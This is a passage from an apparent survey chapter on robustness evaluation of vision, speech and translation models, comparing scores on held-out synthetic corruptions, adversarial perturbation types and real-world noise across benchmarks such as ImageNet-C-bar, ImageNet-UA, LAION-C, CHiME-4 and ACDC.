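| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 58% |
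| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 55% |

Every method does worse on the new corruptions, by amounts that range from 0.7 to 7.3 points, and the ranking changes. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian also falls behind AutoAugment, which it had beaten by 5.7 points. Somebody who chose Patch Gaussian for its ImageNet-C score would have got a model barely better than the baseline on the new types. (The last three rows are less comparable with the baseline, because those networks came ready-made from other researchers, who had used different training settings.)

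The similarity between augmentations and test corruptions is a more likely explanation than the new suite simply being harder. Mintun and colleagues tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as a newer architecture or more training data. The models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent increase. Similarity may not explain every row, however. Stylized-ImageNet doesn't look like any of the corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mostly with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new suite.

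Even the remaining gains depend heavily on which perturbation types are in the suite. Without the blue-noise sample and the checkerboard, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, against 57.4% for the baseline, though AugMix would still be about 3 points ahead. Every method improved greatly on the blue-noise sample, the type with the largest gains, but it may not be very new because it is similar in kind to impulse noise. Although the two are far apart in the feature space, Mintun and colleagues suspect a flaw in their measure, perhaps because impulse noise has bright pixels and the blue-noise sample has dark ones.

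### A test set of corruptions

Machine learning researchers usually train on one set of examples, make design choices with a second and report results on a third. Mintun and colleagues argue that corruption tests need the same division. The alterations used in training are then the training set, and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations. If many researchers keep the methods that do best on the same 15 types, those methods will probably suit those types in particular.

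The proposal is to use one group of corruption types during development and keep a dissimilar group for the final test. ImageNet-C's four development types resemble its main 15 too closely for this, so good results on the main 15 after developing on those four are weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

AugMix and DeepAugment, which combine many kinds of alteration, both keep more than half of their gain on ImageNet-C-bar. On CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues also drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix and trained networks on subsets of them. About 1,000 random alterations matched the full method, which normally generates some 5 million. Training only on the alterations closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about 1 point, while training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about 5.

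So a network loses little robustness to a corruption when most of its training alterations are unlike it, as long as a few are similar. That favors broad training, because each added kind of alteration may bring robustness to a whole family of corruptions with little loss of robustness to the rest. Adding a modest number of streaky, half-opaque smears to the firm's training images would probably help more with salt than adding much more Gaussian noise. Some tool-using AI agents likewise improve on kinds of error absent from their training.

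### Transfer between worst-case perturbations

At each step of training against worst-case perturbations, a program searches for a harmful change to every training image, and the network then learns from the changed images. Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to two types of worst-case perturbation can be incompatible in a toy problem, but the conflict could be weaker for real photographs.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this on 100 classes of full-size ImageNet pictures. They used the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes from Tramèr and Boneh's proof and three other types of worst-case perturbation:

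- $\ell_2$ changes, with a limit on the straight-line distance between the old and new image
- JPEG changes, which alter the numbers that the JPEG format stores instead of the pixels
- elastic changes, which warp the picture

Each perturbation type had six or seven sizes, which made 32 combinations. The researchers trained separate ResNet-50s against the various types and sizes and tested each network against all 32 combinations.

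Networks trained against large warps generally got better at handling large warps and worse at handling all four other types of perturbation. Compared with training against $\ell_\infty$ changes, training against $\ell_2$ changes gave slightly lower accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes and higher accuracy under every other type.

The choice of perturbation sizes can hide such effects. A network trained against $\ell_2$ changes appears robust to small warps, but it lacks most of this robustness against large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each type over a range of sizes. The smallest size should hardly reduce the accuracy of a network trained against that type, and the largest should either defeat such a network or confuse people. They also deliberately chose unequal ranges from their own results to show how easily a tester can make one type look stronger than another.

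### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, then built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from six types of perturbation that a network shouldn't train on. Three are the $\ell_1$, elastic and JPEG perturbations, and the others are worst-case versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise, a striped texture. The fog comes from the same diamond-square algorithm as in ImageNet-C, but a search chooses the settings to cause errors. In their examples, random fog and snow had little effect on the classifiers, while the optimized versions produced confident mistakes. The optimized snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so an image can look less damaged to a person and still be harder for the model to classify.

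To compare types of different strength, they divide the network's accuracy by what specialized training can achieve. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)$ be the accuracy of model $M$ under type $A$ at size $\varepsilon_k$, and let $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ be the best accuracy that any of their networks trained against $A$ reached at that size. The score for one type, *unforeseen adversarial robustness* (UAR), is

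$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

mUAR is the mean UAR over the six held-out types. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, the reference accuracies average about 60%, so a UAR of 89 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 54%.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR for $\ell_\infty$ | mUAR on held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
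| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ size 16 and $\ell_2$ size 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes helps with the held-out types. Even the weakest result with size 32 is more than twice the score for ordinary training. But a tester who looked only at $\ell_\infty$ robustness would choose size 16 over size 4, and would get a network that does worse on the held-out types and makes many more mistakes on clean images.

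Adding a second type of perturbation to the training barely helped. Training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes together took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. The best networks trained directly against a given type score above 80 on it, and often above 90, so training on familiar types misses a large part of the achievable robustness.

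Random augmentation also helped somewhat. AugMix, which doesn't search for harmful changes, raised ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. That is far below the score from $\ell_2$ training, but clean accuracy rose slightly. Kang and colleagues also tested a larger network trained on about a billion images. It scored 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same architecture without the extra data, so the extra data gave only a modest gain.

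### Fine-tuned models and 23 perturbation types

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch. In practice, people often take a model already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own, much smaller dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines whether robustness carries over in this setting. It covers all 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained models, two training objectives, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets, including flowers, cars and satellite pictures.

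All of them trained against only one perturbation type, $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The test used 23 types. Twelve were worst-case perturbations, from four search procedures under each of the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, and eleven were corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The study reports accuracy for five groups: clean images, each of the three limits, and the corruptions together. With six datasets and five groups, the highest possible total is 30. The 1,440 combinations, each measured on five groups, give 7,200 measurements.

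The best combination scored 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. It used ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet), with all its weights then fine-tuned for 50 rounds. The training objective, TRADES, penalizes wrong answers on clean images and answers that change when the image is perturbed. On two of the datasets, the best combinations had accuracies above 80% in every group.

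The models all trained against the same perturbation, but their totals ranged from 2.7 to 19.8 after the same 50 rounds of fine-tuning. After only five rounds, the best total was 7.7. The pretrained model and the amount of fine-tuning affect robustness so much that a list of the perturbations used in training is a poor guide to it by itself. Pretraining against worst-case perturbations gave the best results when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer, but with full fine-tuning, the best model pretrained this way came ninth.

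A combination that did well in one group usually did well in the others. Averaged over all pairs of groups and all six datasets, the rank correlation was 0.795, and it was higher for large models (0.85) than for small ones (0.61). These figures can't be compared directly with the results for networks trained from scratch, which look less encouraging. Mintun and colleagues kept the network the same and varied the training perturbations, whereas this study kept the training perturbation the same and varied nearly everything else. Some combinations learned their task badly, and those would score low in every group whether or not robustness transfers.

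The figure of 23 also makes the test look more unfamiliar than it was. Only three of the five groups contained new kinds of change, because the $\ell_\infty$ group used the same limit as the training and the clean images weren't perturbed. The corruptions were all at severity 3 and were combined into a single score, which could hide a complete failure on one of them.

### When the model may have seen the test before

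Web images already contain many of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web, for the names of these corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it handles unfamiliar images well or because it has seen similar ones in training, and its score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

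Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C, a suite of six perturbation types so artificial that they should hardly ever occur on the web. Each type has five severities. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they used 16 categories. They tested 58 vision models and, in a laboratory, 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the severities. EVA-G had the highest average of the vision models, and the ResNet-50 was trained with an improved recipe.

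| Perturbation type | What it does | EVA-G | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar color | 48.8 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 53.6 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and separates the colors | 70.8 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
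| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other pictures | 53.4 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| **Mean** | | 67.5 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues give several reasons to think that these types are less familiar. Models that do almost equally well on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the features of two image collections are less alike. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The differences between models are weaker evidence than the distances, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

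When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on the six types, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The pictures therefore contain enough information to solve most of the task, and the low scores before fine-tuning mostly reflect the model's failure to use it. Geirhos and colleagues found the same gap between a network that had trained on a type of noise and one that hadn't.

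But the better models have improved a lot since 2018. EVA-G is 8.6 points more accurate than this ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet (89.8% against 81.2%) and 47.6 points more accurate on LAION-C. If these types are as rare on the web as Li and colleagues believe, familiarity with them can't explain most of that difference. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 54.1%, well above the average person and close to the best human score. That human score combines the best participant's result on each type, since nobody saw all six.

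The average combines three perturbations on which EVA-G is behind the best human (mosaics, vertical lines and glitches) with three on which it is far ahead. Geometric shapes cover 62% of the object at the lowest severity and 93% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models sometimes recognize an object from the visible background. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it would count as robust to the shapes in this test, but it might well fail if the same shapes covered a boat in a car park.

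Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that if we pick two of the models at random, the one that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C about 83% of the time. A tester can therefore still use ImageNet-C scores to help choose between models, though the scores don't predict how accurate the chosen model will be on a new type of perturbation. In time, models may be trained on LAION-C's perturbations too, because its pictures and code are now on the web.

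## Comparisons of synthetic noise with real noise

All the held-out perturbation types in these experiments were synthetic too. A network that copes with a new type of synthetic noise may still fail on noise from a real camera, microphone or keyboard, so other researchers have tested the same systems on both synthetic and real noise and compared the results.

Recordings with real noise are expensive to collect, and testers often can't tell from them what caused an error. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Speech Robust Bench* that nobody controls the noise sources in natural speech recordings, or even knows all of them. One amateur recording may combine hiss from a cheap microphone, background noise and an unusual pronunciation. With synthetic noise, a tester can change one of these at a time.

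### Three standards of agreement

Synthetic and real results can agree in three ways, listed here from strictest to loosest. They give the *same score* if each model makes as many errors on synthetic noise as on real noise, the *same ranking* if the models come out in the same order on both, and the *same choice* if the same model does best on both. Each kind of agreement guarantees the looser ones but not the stricter ones. A firm that wants to promise an error rate below 5% needs the same score, but the same choice is enough for a firm that has to pick one of two camera models.

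*Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports how eleven speech recognition systems built by others perform on CHiME-4, a benchmark with real and simulated recordings. The real recordings are of people speaking in noisy places, and the simulated ones combine clean speech with recorded background noise. The score is the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

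| System | Real error (%) | Simulated error (%) | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 4.66 | 6.11 | 1 | 2 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 5.35 | 7.06 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 5.36 | 7.57 | 3 | 5 |
| Whisper Large-v3 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 5.66 | 7.46 | 5 | 4 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 6.01 | 9.04 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.58 | 5.67 | 7 | 1 |
| Parakeet-v3 | 6.61 | 8.82 | 8 | 8 |
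| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.62 | 8.13 | 9 | 6 |
| Canary-1B-v2 | 7.19 | 9.73 | 10 | 10 |
| Doubao-LLM ASR | 9.95 | 11.62 | 11 | 11 |

Ten of the eleven systems make more errors on the simulated recordings than on the real ones, with average errors of 8.1% and 6.3% respectively. The rankings agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.68, or 0.87 if Gemini 3 Flash is excluded.

The best system also differs between the simulated and real recordings. Gemini 3 Flash does best on the simulated ones but comes seventh on the real ones, where its word error rate is 6.58%, 1.9 points higher than the best system's 4.66%. Among models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-ASR does best on both sets. Whether the two sets agree on the best system therefore depends on which systems are candidates, and it's useful to know how much a wrong choice raises the error rate as well as whether the choice was wrong.

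### Removing noise from photographs

A denoiser is a program that removes noise from a picture. Researchers usually tested denoisers by adding Gaussian noise to clean photographs, because they could then compare the output with the original. Photographs with real noise normally had no clean version to compare with.

Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, solved this by photographing each scene twice from a tripod. They took the noisy picture with a high light sensitivity (ISO) and a short exposure. For the reference picture, they divided the sensitivity and multiplied the exposure time by the same number, which gives the same brightness with very little noise. They then corrected the reference for tiny camera movements, changes in the light and inexact exposure settings. The benchmark has 50 scenes from four cameras, one of them in a phone. The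 delivery robot's makers could similarly photograph streets through a clean lens cover and then a salty one.

The score is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* in decibels,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the cleaned picture and the reference. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

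In earlier tests with Gaussian noise, several newer methods, including WNNM, NCSR and TNRD, had outperformed BM3D, a method from 2007. Plötz and Roth ran eight methods on three versions of the real photographs: raw sensor values, raw values transformed so that the noise was about equally strong in dark and bright areas, and ordinary color pictures (sRGB). Scores for the color pictures can't be compared with the others.

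| Method | Raw | Raw, noise evened out | Color picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| WNNM | 46.29 | 47.10 | 34.44 |
| EPLL | 46.34 | 46.85 | 33.51 |
| KSVD | 45.53 | 46.86 | 36.55 |
| FoE | 45.77 | 44.11 | 34.49 |
| NCSR | 42.86 | 47.06 | 33.81 |
| TNRD | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |
| MLP | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| *No denoising* | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 |

On raw values, BM3D performs best whether or not the noise is evened out. Evening out the noise shrinks its lead over WNNM to 0.04 decibels, a negligible difference of about 1% in squared error. Even then, TNRD and MLP, which were trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, have roughly 40% more squared error than BM3D. On color pictures, KSVD performs best by almost 2 decibels, and TNRD makes the pictures very slightly worse.

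### Why sensor noise isn't Gaussian noise

The Gaussian noise in these tests has the same strength at every pixel, and each pixel's error is independent of its neighbors'. Noise in a camera is different. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in their number grows with brightness. Plötz and Roth model the variance of the noise at a pixel with true brightness $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

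$$\sigma^2(y)=\beta_1 y+\beta_2,$$

where $\beta_2$ covers noise that doesn't depend on the light, such as noise from the electronics. For one of their cameras at its lowest sensitivity, $\beta_1$ is about $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\beta_2$ about $10^{-8}$. The standard deviation of the noise is then about seven times as large at medium brightness ($y=0.5$) as in deep shadow ($y=0.01$).

A sensor cuts off values below black or above its maximum, so the noise no longer averages to zero near either limit. Each pixel of a typical sensor records only one color, and the camera fills in the other two from neighboring pixels, which spreads a single error over several pixels and colors.

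These differences explain much of the change in ranking. Evening out the noise raises NCSR's score by 4.2 decibels and brings it almost level with BM3D, so NCSR's poor result on raw values came mostly from its assumption that noise has the same strength everywhere. The camera's color processing also affects the scores. In the final color picture, BM3D scores 37.95 when run on the evened-out raw values but 34.61 when run after the conversion to color.

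The comparison doesn't isolate the type of noise, because Plötz and Roth took the Gaussian results from earlier papers, which used different photographs and noise strengths. The real noise had an average standard deviation of about 2.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, while most Gaussian tests start at 10. This put MLP at a disadvantage, since its ready-made versions were for strengths of 10, 25 and 35. Plötz and Roth trained TNRD for ten strengths that covered the real range, but it did no better.

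Anaya and Barbu (2014), in *RENOIR*, had already found a similar result with stronger noise. They photographed 120 dimly lit scenes with three cameras, whose noise had average standard deviations of 12 to 19. BM3D averaged 36.4 decibels and the five other methods 33.6 to 35.1, although three of those five had matched or beaten BM3D on synthetic noise. Anaya and Barbu used a version of BM3D made for color pictures, which may have given it an advantage. Plötz and Roth had every method treat each color channel separately, so that advantage can't explain BM3D's success in their study. The two studies have different weaknesses but reach the same result, so the result probably isn't an accident of either.

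A tester could generate more realistic noise from the brightness formula, but would need the right settings. Anaya and Barbu tried a standard method of estimating them from a single noisy photograph and found that it underestimated the noise in bright areas by about 40%. They suspect that correlations between neighboring pixels cause the error.

### Street scenes in bad weather

A segmentation model labels every pixel in a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities in ordinary weather. For synthetic noise, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to other Cityscapes photographs, all at severity 3. For real noise, they used ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets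 at night and in fog, rain and snow.

A model's score is its *mean intersection over union*. This is the area where the model's labels for a class overlap the correct ones, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all classes. The table gives the correlation across models between scores on synthetic noise and scores on real noise.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
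| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The correlation of 0.759 seems too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers needn't photograph bad weather. A linear fit on the synthetic scores accounts for 58% of the variation in the real ones, so two models could well rank differently on real corruptions than on synthetic ones.

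Differences in the models' general quality may well explain part of the correlation. The models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and a model that does better on clean pictures usually does better on damaged ones too, whatever the damage. The correlations do not adjust for this. They also reflect only the order and relative spacing of the models' scores, so they would be just as high if every model scored 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog.

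The correlations for single conditions are uncertain because they come from few models. For the 26 models that Agnihotri and colleagues list for Cityscapes, the usual 95% interval is about 0.72 to 0.94 for synthetic snow against real snow, −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog against real fog, and 0.40 to 0.85 for synthetic frost against real fog. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related. Synthetic snow still seems to be a better guide to real snow than synthetic fog is to real fog, but it's less clear that synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does.

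The synthetic snow has the highest correlation of all, even though a person can easily tell it from real snow, so looking realistic isn't a good criterion for choosing a simulation. The weak result for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, whereas night makes them darker and adds headlights and street lamps. The low correlation is evidence that the two conditions are poorly matched, and we can infer little from it about how well a careful simulation of night would do.

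Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each model's lowest score on any of the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with its results on ACDC than its mean score did. A tester who reports the lowest score because a single failure would be serious may therefore predict real performance no less accurately than one who reports the mean, at least for these models.

### Tracking a moving camera

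A robot can estimate its position from its camera's video. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) examines whether synthetic noise leads to the right choice between two learned programs that do this, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. It measures error as the root mean square distance between the estimated and true positions over a whole drive, after aligning the two paths.

They applied synthetic noise to one drive from KITTI, a standard set of driving videos, in three ways:

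- Image transforms, such as blur, compression and changes in brightness, ignore how far away things are. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 settings.
- Geometry-aware effects, such as rain, fog and low light, use the depth or structure of the scene where that matters. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 settings.
- Compound effects combine a change in contrast with rain, fog or brightness. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in 14 of 15 settings.

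Someone who tested with only the simple image transforms would probably have chosen DPVO, while someone who tested with only the geometry-aware effects would certainly have chosen DROID-SLAM. However, the 33 out of 33 is weaker evidence than it looks, because those settings come from seven effects at up to five severities, with one run each on the same drive, so the results are far from independent.

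For real noise, Thomas and colleagues used drives from 4Seasons, a set of videos recorded in different weather and light. The table gives DPVO's error minus DROID-SLAM's, in meters, so a positive number means DROID-SLAM was more accurate. The synthetic figures are averages over five severity levels.

| Real condition | Compound effect | Difference, synthetic | Difference, real |
|---|---|---|---|
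| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | 17.96 | 16.40 |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | 2.27 | 5.15 |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | 5.51 | −10.85 |

The compound effects lead to the right choice for rain and winter but the wrong one for evening. This is weak evidence, because choosing by coin toss would get at least two of the three conditions right half the time.

The evening result also suggests that more elaborate simulations aren't always safer. When Thomas and colleagues changed only the brightness or only the contrast, DPVO did better than DROID-SLAM at every severity, as it did on the real evening drive. A tester who relied on the geometry-aware version of low light, or on the compound effect, would have chosen DROID-SLAM. This is only one case, and the simplest simulations may have been right by luck.

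The real drives differ from the KITTI drive in route, camera and motion as well as weather. The uncontrolled change of route is a serious problem because, even on clean KITTI videos, DPVO was much better on one drive and DROID-SLAM was much better on another. The change of route alone could therefore have reversed their ranking in the evening.

Thomas and colleagues don't expect the synthetic errors to equal the real ones. Severity is also an unreliable measure of difficulty here. In geometry-aware rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 meters at severity 1 to 87.9 meters at severity 5. They suggest that heavier rain changes which parts of the picture the program can use, and that this may lead it to a different path.

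### Spelling mistakes in translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that read words letter by letter and translate French, German and Czech into English. They used four kinds of synthetic error: swapping two neighboring letters, scrambling the middle of a word, scrambling the whole word, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

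The natural errors were misspellings that people had really made, collected from corrections to Wikipedia and essays by language learners. Every word in the test sentences that had a collected misspelling was replaced, which changed 40 to 51% of the words, so the frequency of the errors is artificial.

The table gives BLEU scores for French after training on different kinds of text. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

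| Training text | Clean test | Mean of four synthetic tests | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| Fully scrambled words | 39.5 | 30.4 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 39.2 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 7.1 | 36.0 |
| All three kinds of error | 37.0 | 36.4 | 31.8 |

The model trained on scrambled words and keyboard typos scores 38.8 on the synthetic tests, close to its 39.2 on clean text. On natural errors it scores only 18.7, barely more than a model trained on clean text. The model trained on natural errors has the lowest average on the synthetic tests and the highest score on the natural ones. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of error, but a tester who had only the synthetic tests would have rejected it. Training on synthetic errors alone did not raise the score on natural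 errors by more than 1.6 points in any of the three languages.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got the opposite result with the same benchmark and similar collections of natural errors. Their training on synthetic errors raised the score on natural errors from 12.5 to 23.3 in German, from 11.5 to 19.4 in French and from 16.6 to 18.9 in Czech. In German, that recovers half of what the natural errors had cost. The recipes differ in several ways:

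| | 2017 recipe | 2019 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error | Swapped letters, scrambled words, keyboard typos | Deleted, inserted, substituted and swapped letters |
| Words affected | Nearly all that are long enough | About 40% |
| Mixing | One kind per sentence | A new draw for each word |
| Repeated training passes | Same errors every time | New errors every time |
| Largest gain on German natural errors | 1.6 points | 10.9 points |

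The kinds of error used in training seem to matter most. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of the training noise, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, which removed most of the gain. Leaving out insertions lowered it to 18.8, and leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. They also trained with one kind of error at a time, applied to 10% of the words. Deletions alone raised the score by 4.9 points and swaps alone by 1.6, while substitutions alone lowered it by 0.5.

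The results for swaps and substitutions are close to what Belinkov and Bisk had got, although Karpukhin and colleagues left 90% of the words clean and made new errors in every pass. A milder dose therefore can't be the main reason for the larger gain. (The 2019 system also had a newer kind of network, but its score on natural errors was no better before the noisy training.)

Deletions may help so much because human misspellings often change the length of a word, and none of the errors in the 2017 recipe do. Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of their natural German errors and found that 32% were missing letters and 34% were phonetic spellings. Phonetic spellings can drop a letter too, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions teach the network not to rely on the exact distances between letters.

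The amount of noise in the training data probably explains the difference in results on clean text. Training on scrambled words and typos lowered the clean-text score of Belinkov and Bisk's French model by 3.3 points, while the scores of Karpukhin and colleagues' models changed by less than 1 point in every language.

The large gains also depend on adding natural errors at an artificial rate. The 2019 recipe gained 3.4 points when 9.7% of the German words were misspelled, but only 0.2 when 2.4% were. On real Reddit posts with no added errors, the score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English, which is practically no effect. Such posts have fewer misspellings than one might expect, and much more slang, emoticons and shortened words, such as "catho" for "catholique". The recipe prepared the system for real misspellings, but these are only a minority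 of what is unusual about real informal writing.

### Speech in real and simulated rooms

The most closely matched comparison of synthetic and real noise comes from room acoustics. When somebody speaks across a room, the microphone also picks up reflections from the walls and furniture. An *impulse response* describes how a room changes a single sharp click on its way to the microphone, and a program can apply it to clean speech to simulate how that speech would sound in the room.

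In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) measured 44 impulse responses in an office and simulated the same 44. They did this with bare brick walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels, and used the same clean speech throughout. The measured and simulated versions differ only in the source of the impulse response, so changes of speaker, sentence or route don't affect the comparison.

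Across the 15 leading systems, the average word error rate was 29.0% with measured acoustics and 27.7% with simulated ones. The 95% interval for the average difference, 0.7 to 1.9 points, excludes zero, so the simulated office seems to be slightly too easy. The average absolute difference was 1.7 points. Saini and colleagues, however, describe the differences as small and say they roughly cancel out.

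The measured and simulated rankings should agree very well. Error rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points across systems, while the gaps between measured and simulated results have one of only 1.2, which implies that the two sets of results have a correlation of about 0.98. The simulation is least exact for the less robust systems, which most need testing, with a gap as large as 12.7 points.

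These results all come from one office, and seven of the eight researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator. The measured version is also partly synthetic, because nobody spoke in the office during the test. Neither version includes the way people tend to raise their voices and turn their heads in a real room.

### Training on simulated background noise

Background noise is harder to simulate than a room because it changes from moment to moment. In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) built a simulator that imitates several features of recorded noise, including how loud each frequency is, how the loudness drifts, and how often sudden sounds such as clicks occur. It can also add snippets of other people's speech. They trained two speech models, SeamlessM4T and Whisper, to translate spoken English into written Hindi, using 50 hours of speech with different kinds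 of added noise. They scored the translations with BLEU.

| Noise in training | SeamlessM4T | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 34.2 |
| Gaussian | 46.5 | 30.0 |
| Pink (stronger at low frequencies) | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| Real, from 12 environments | 49.0 | 35.6 |
| Simulator | 49.0 | 35.5 |

Gaussian noise was worse than no noise, especially for Whisper, while the simulator did as well as real noise. A version of the simulator that imitated only the loudness of each frequency scored 45.1 on noisy speech, compared with 47.0 for the full version. Adding other people's speech also helped. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that synthetic noise has to change over time, and sometimes contain voices, to be a good substitute for real noise.

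This is weaker evidence for testing than it may seem. The simulator took its settings from the same collection of recordings that supplied the real noise, so it might do worse at imitating a place for which nobody has recordings. The scores in the main comparison also aren't labeled as being for clean or noisy speech. They may well be for clean speech, because the simulator-trained SeamlessM4T has a word error rate of 42.2% in that comparison, and later runs with various simulator settings averaged 42.2 to 43.8% on clean speech and 43.7 to 45.6% on real noise.

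Those later runs do compare the two tests directly. Averaged over three environments, the error rates on real and simulated noise differed by at most 0.8 points. However, all these models had trained on data from the simulator, and real noise raised their error rates only 1 to 2.4 points above those on clean speech, so the results of the two tests could hardly have differed by much.

### How much a wrong choice costs

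Xie and colleagues also built a benchmark with separate real and simulated recordings of seven acoustic effects, and of mixtures of them. We used their results for seven outside systems to calculate how many more word errors a buyer would get on the real recordings by choosing the system that did best on the simulated ones. The last column gives this difference, in percentage points, from the system that did best on the real recordings.

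| Effect | Best on simulated | Best on real | Cost of choosing by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Seed-ASR | Qwen3-ASR | 0.70 |
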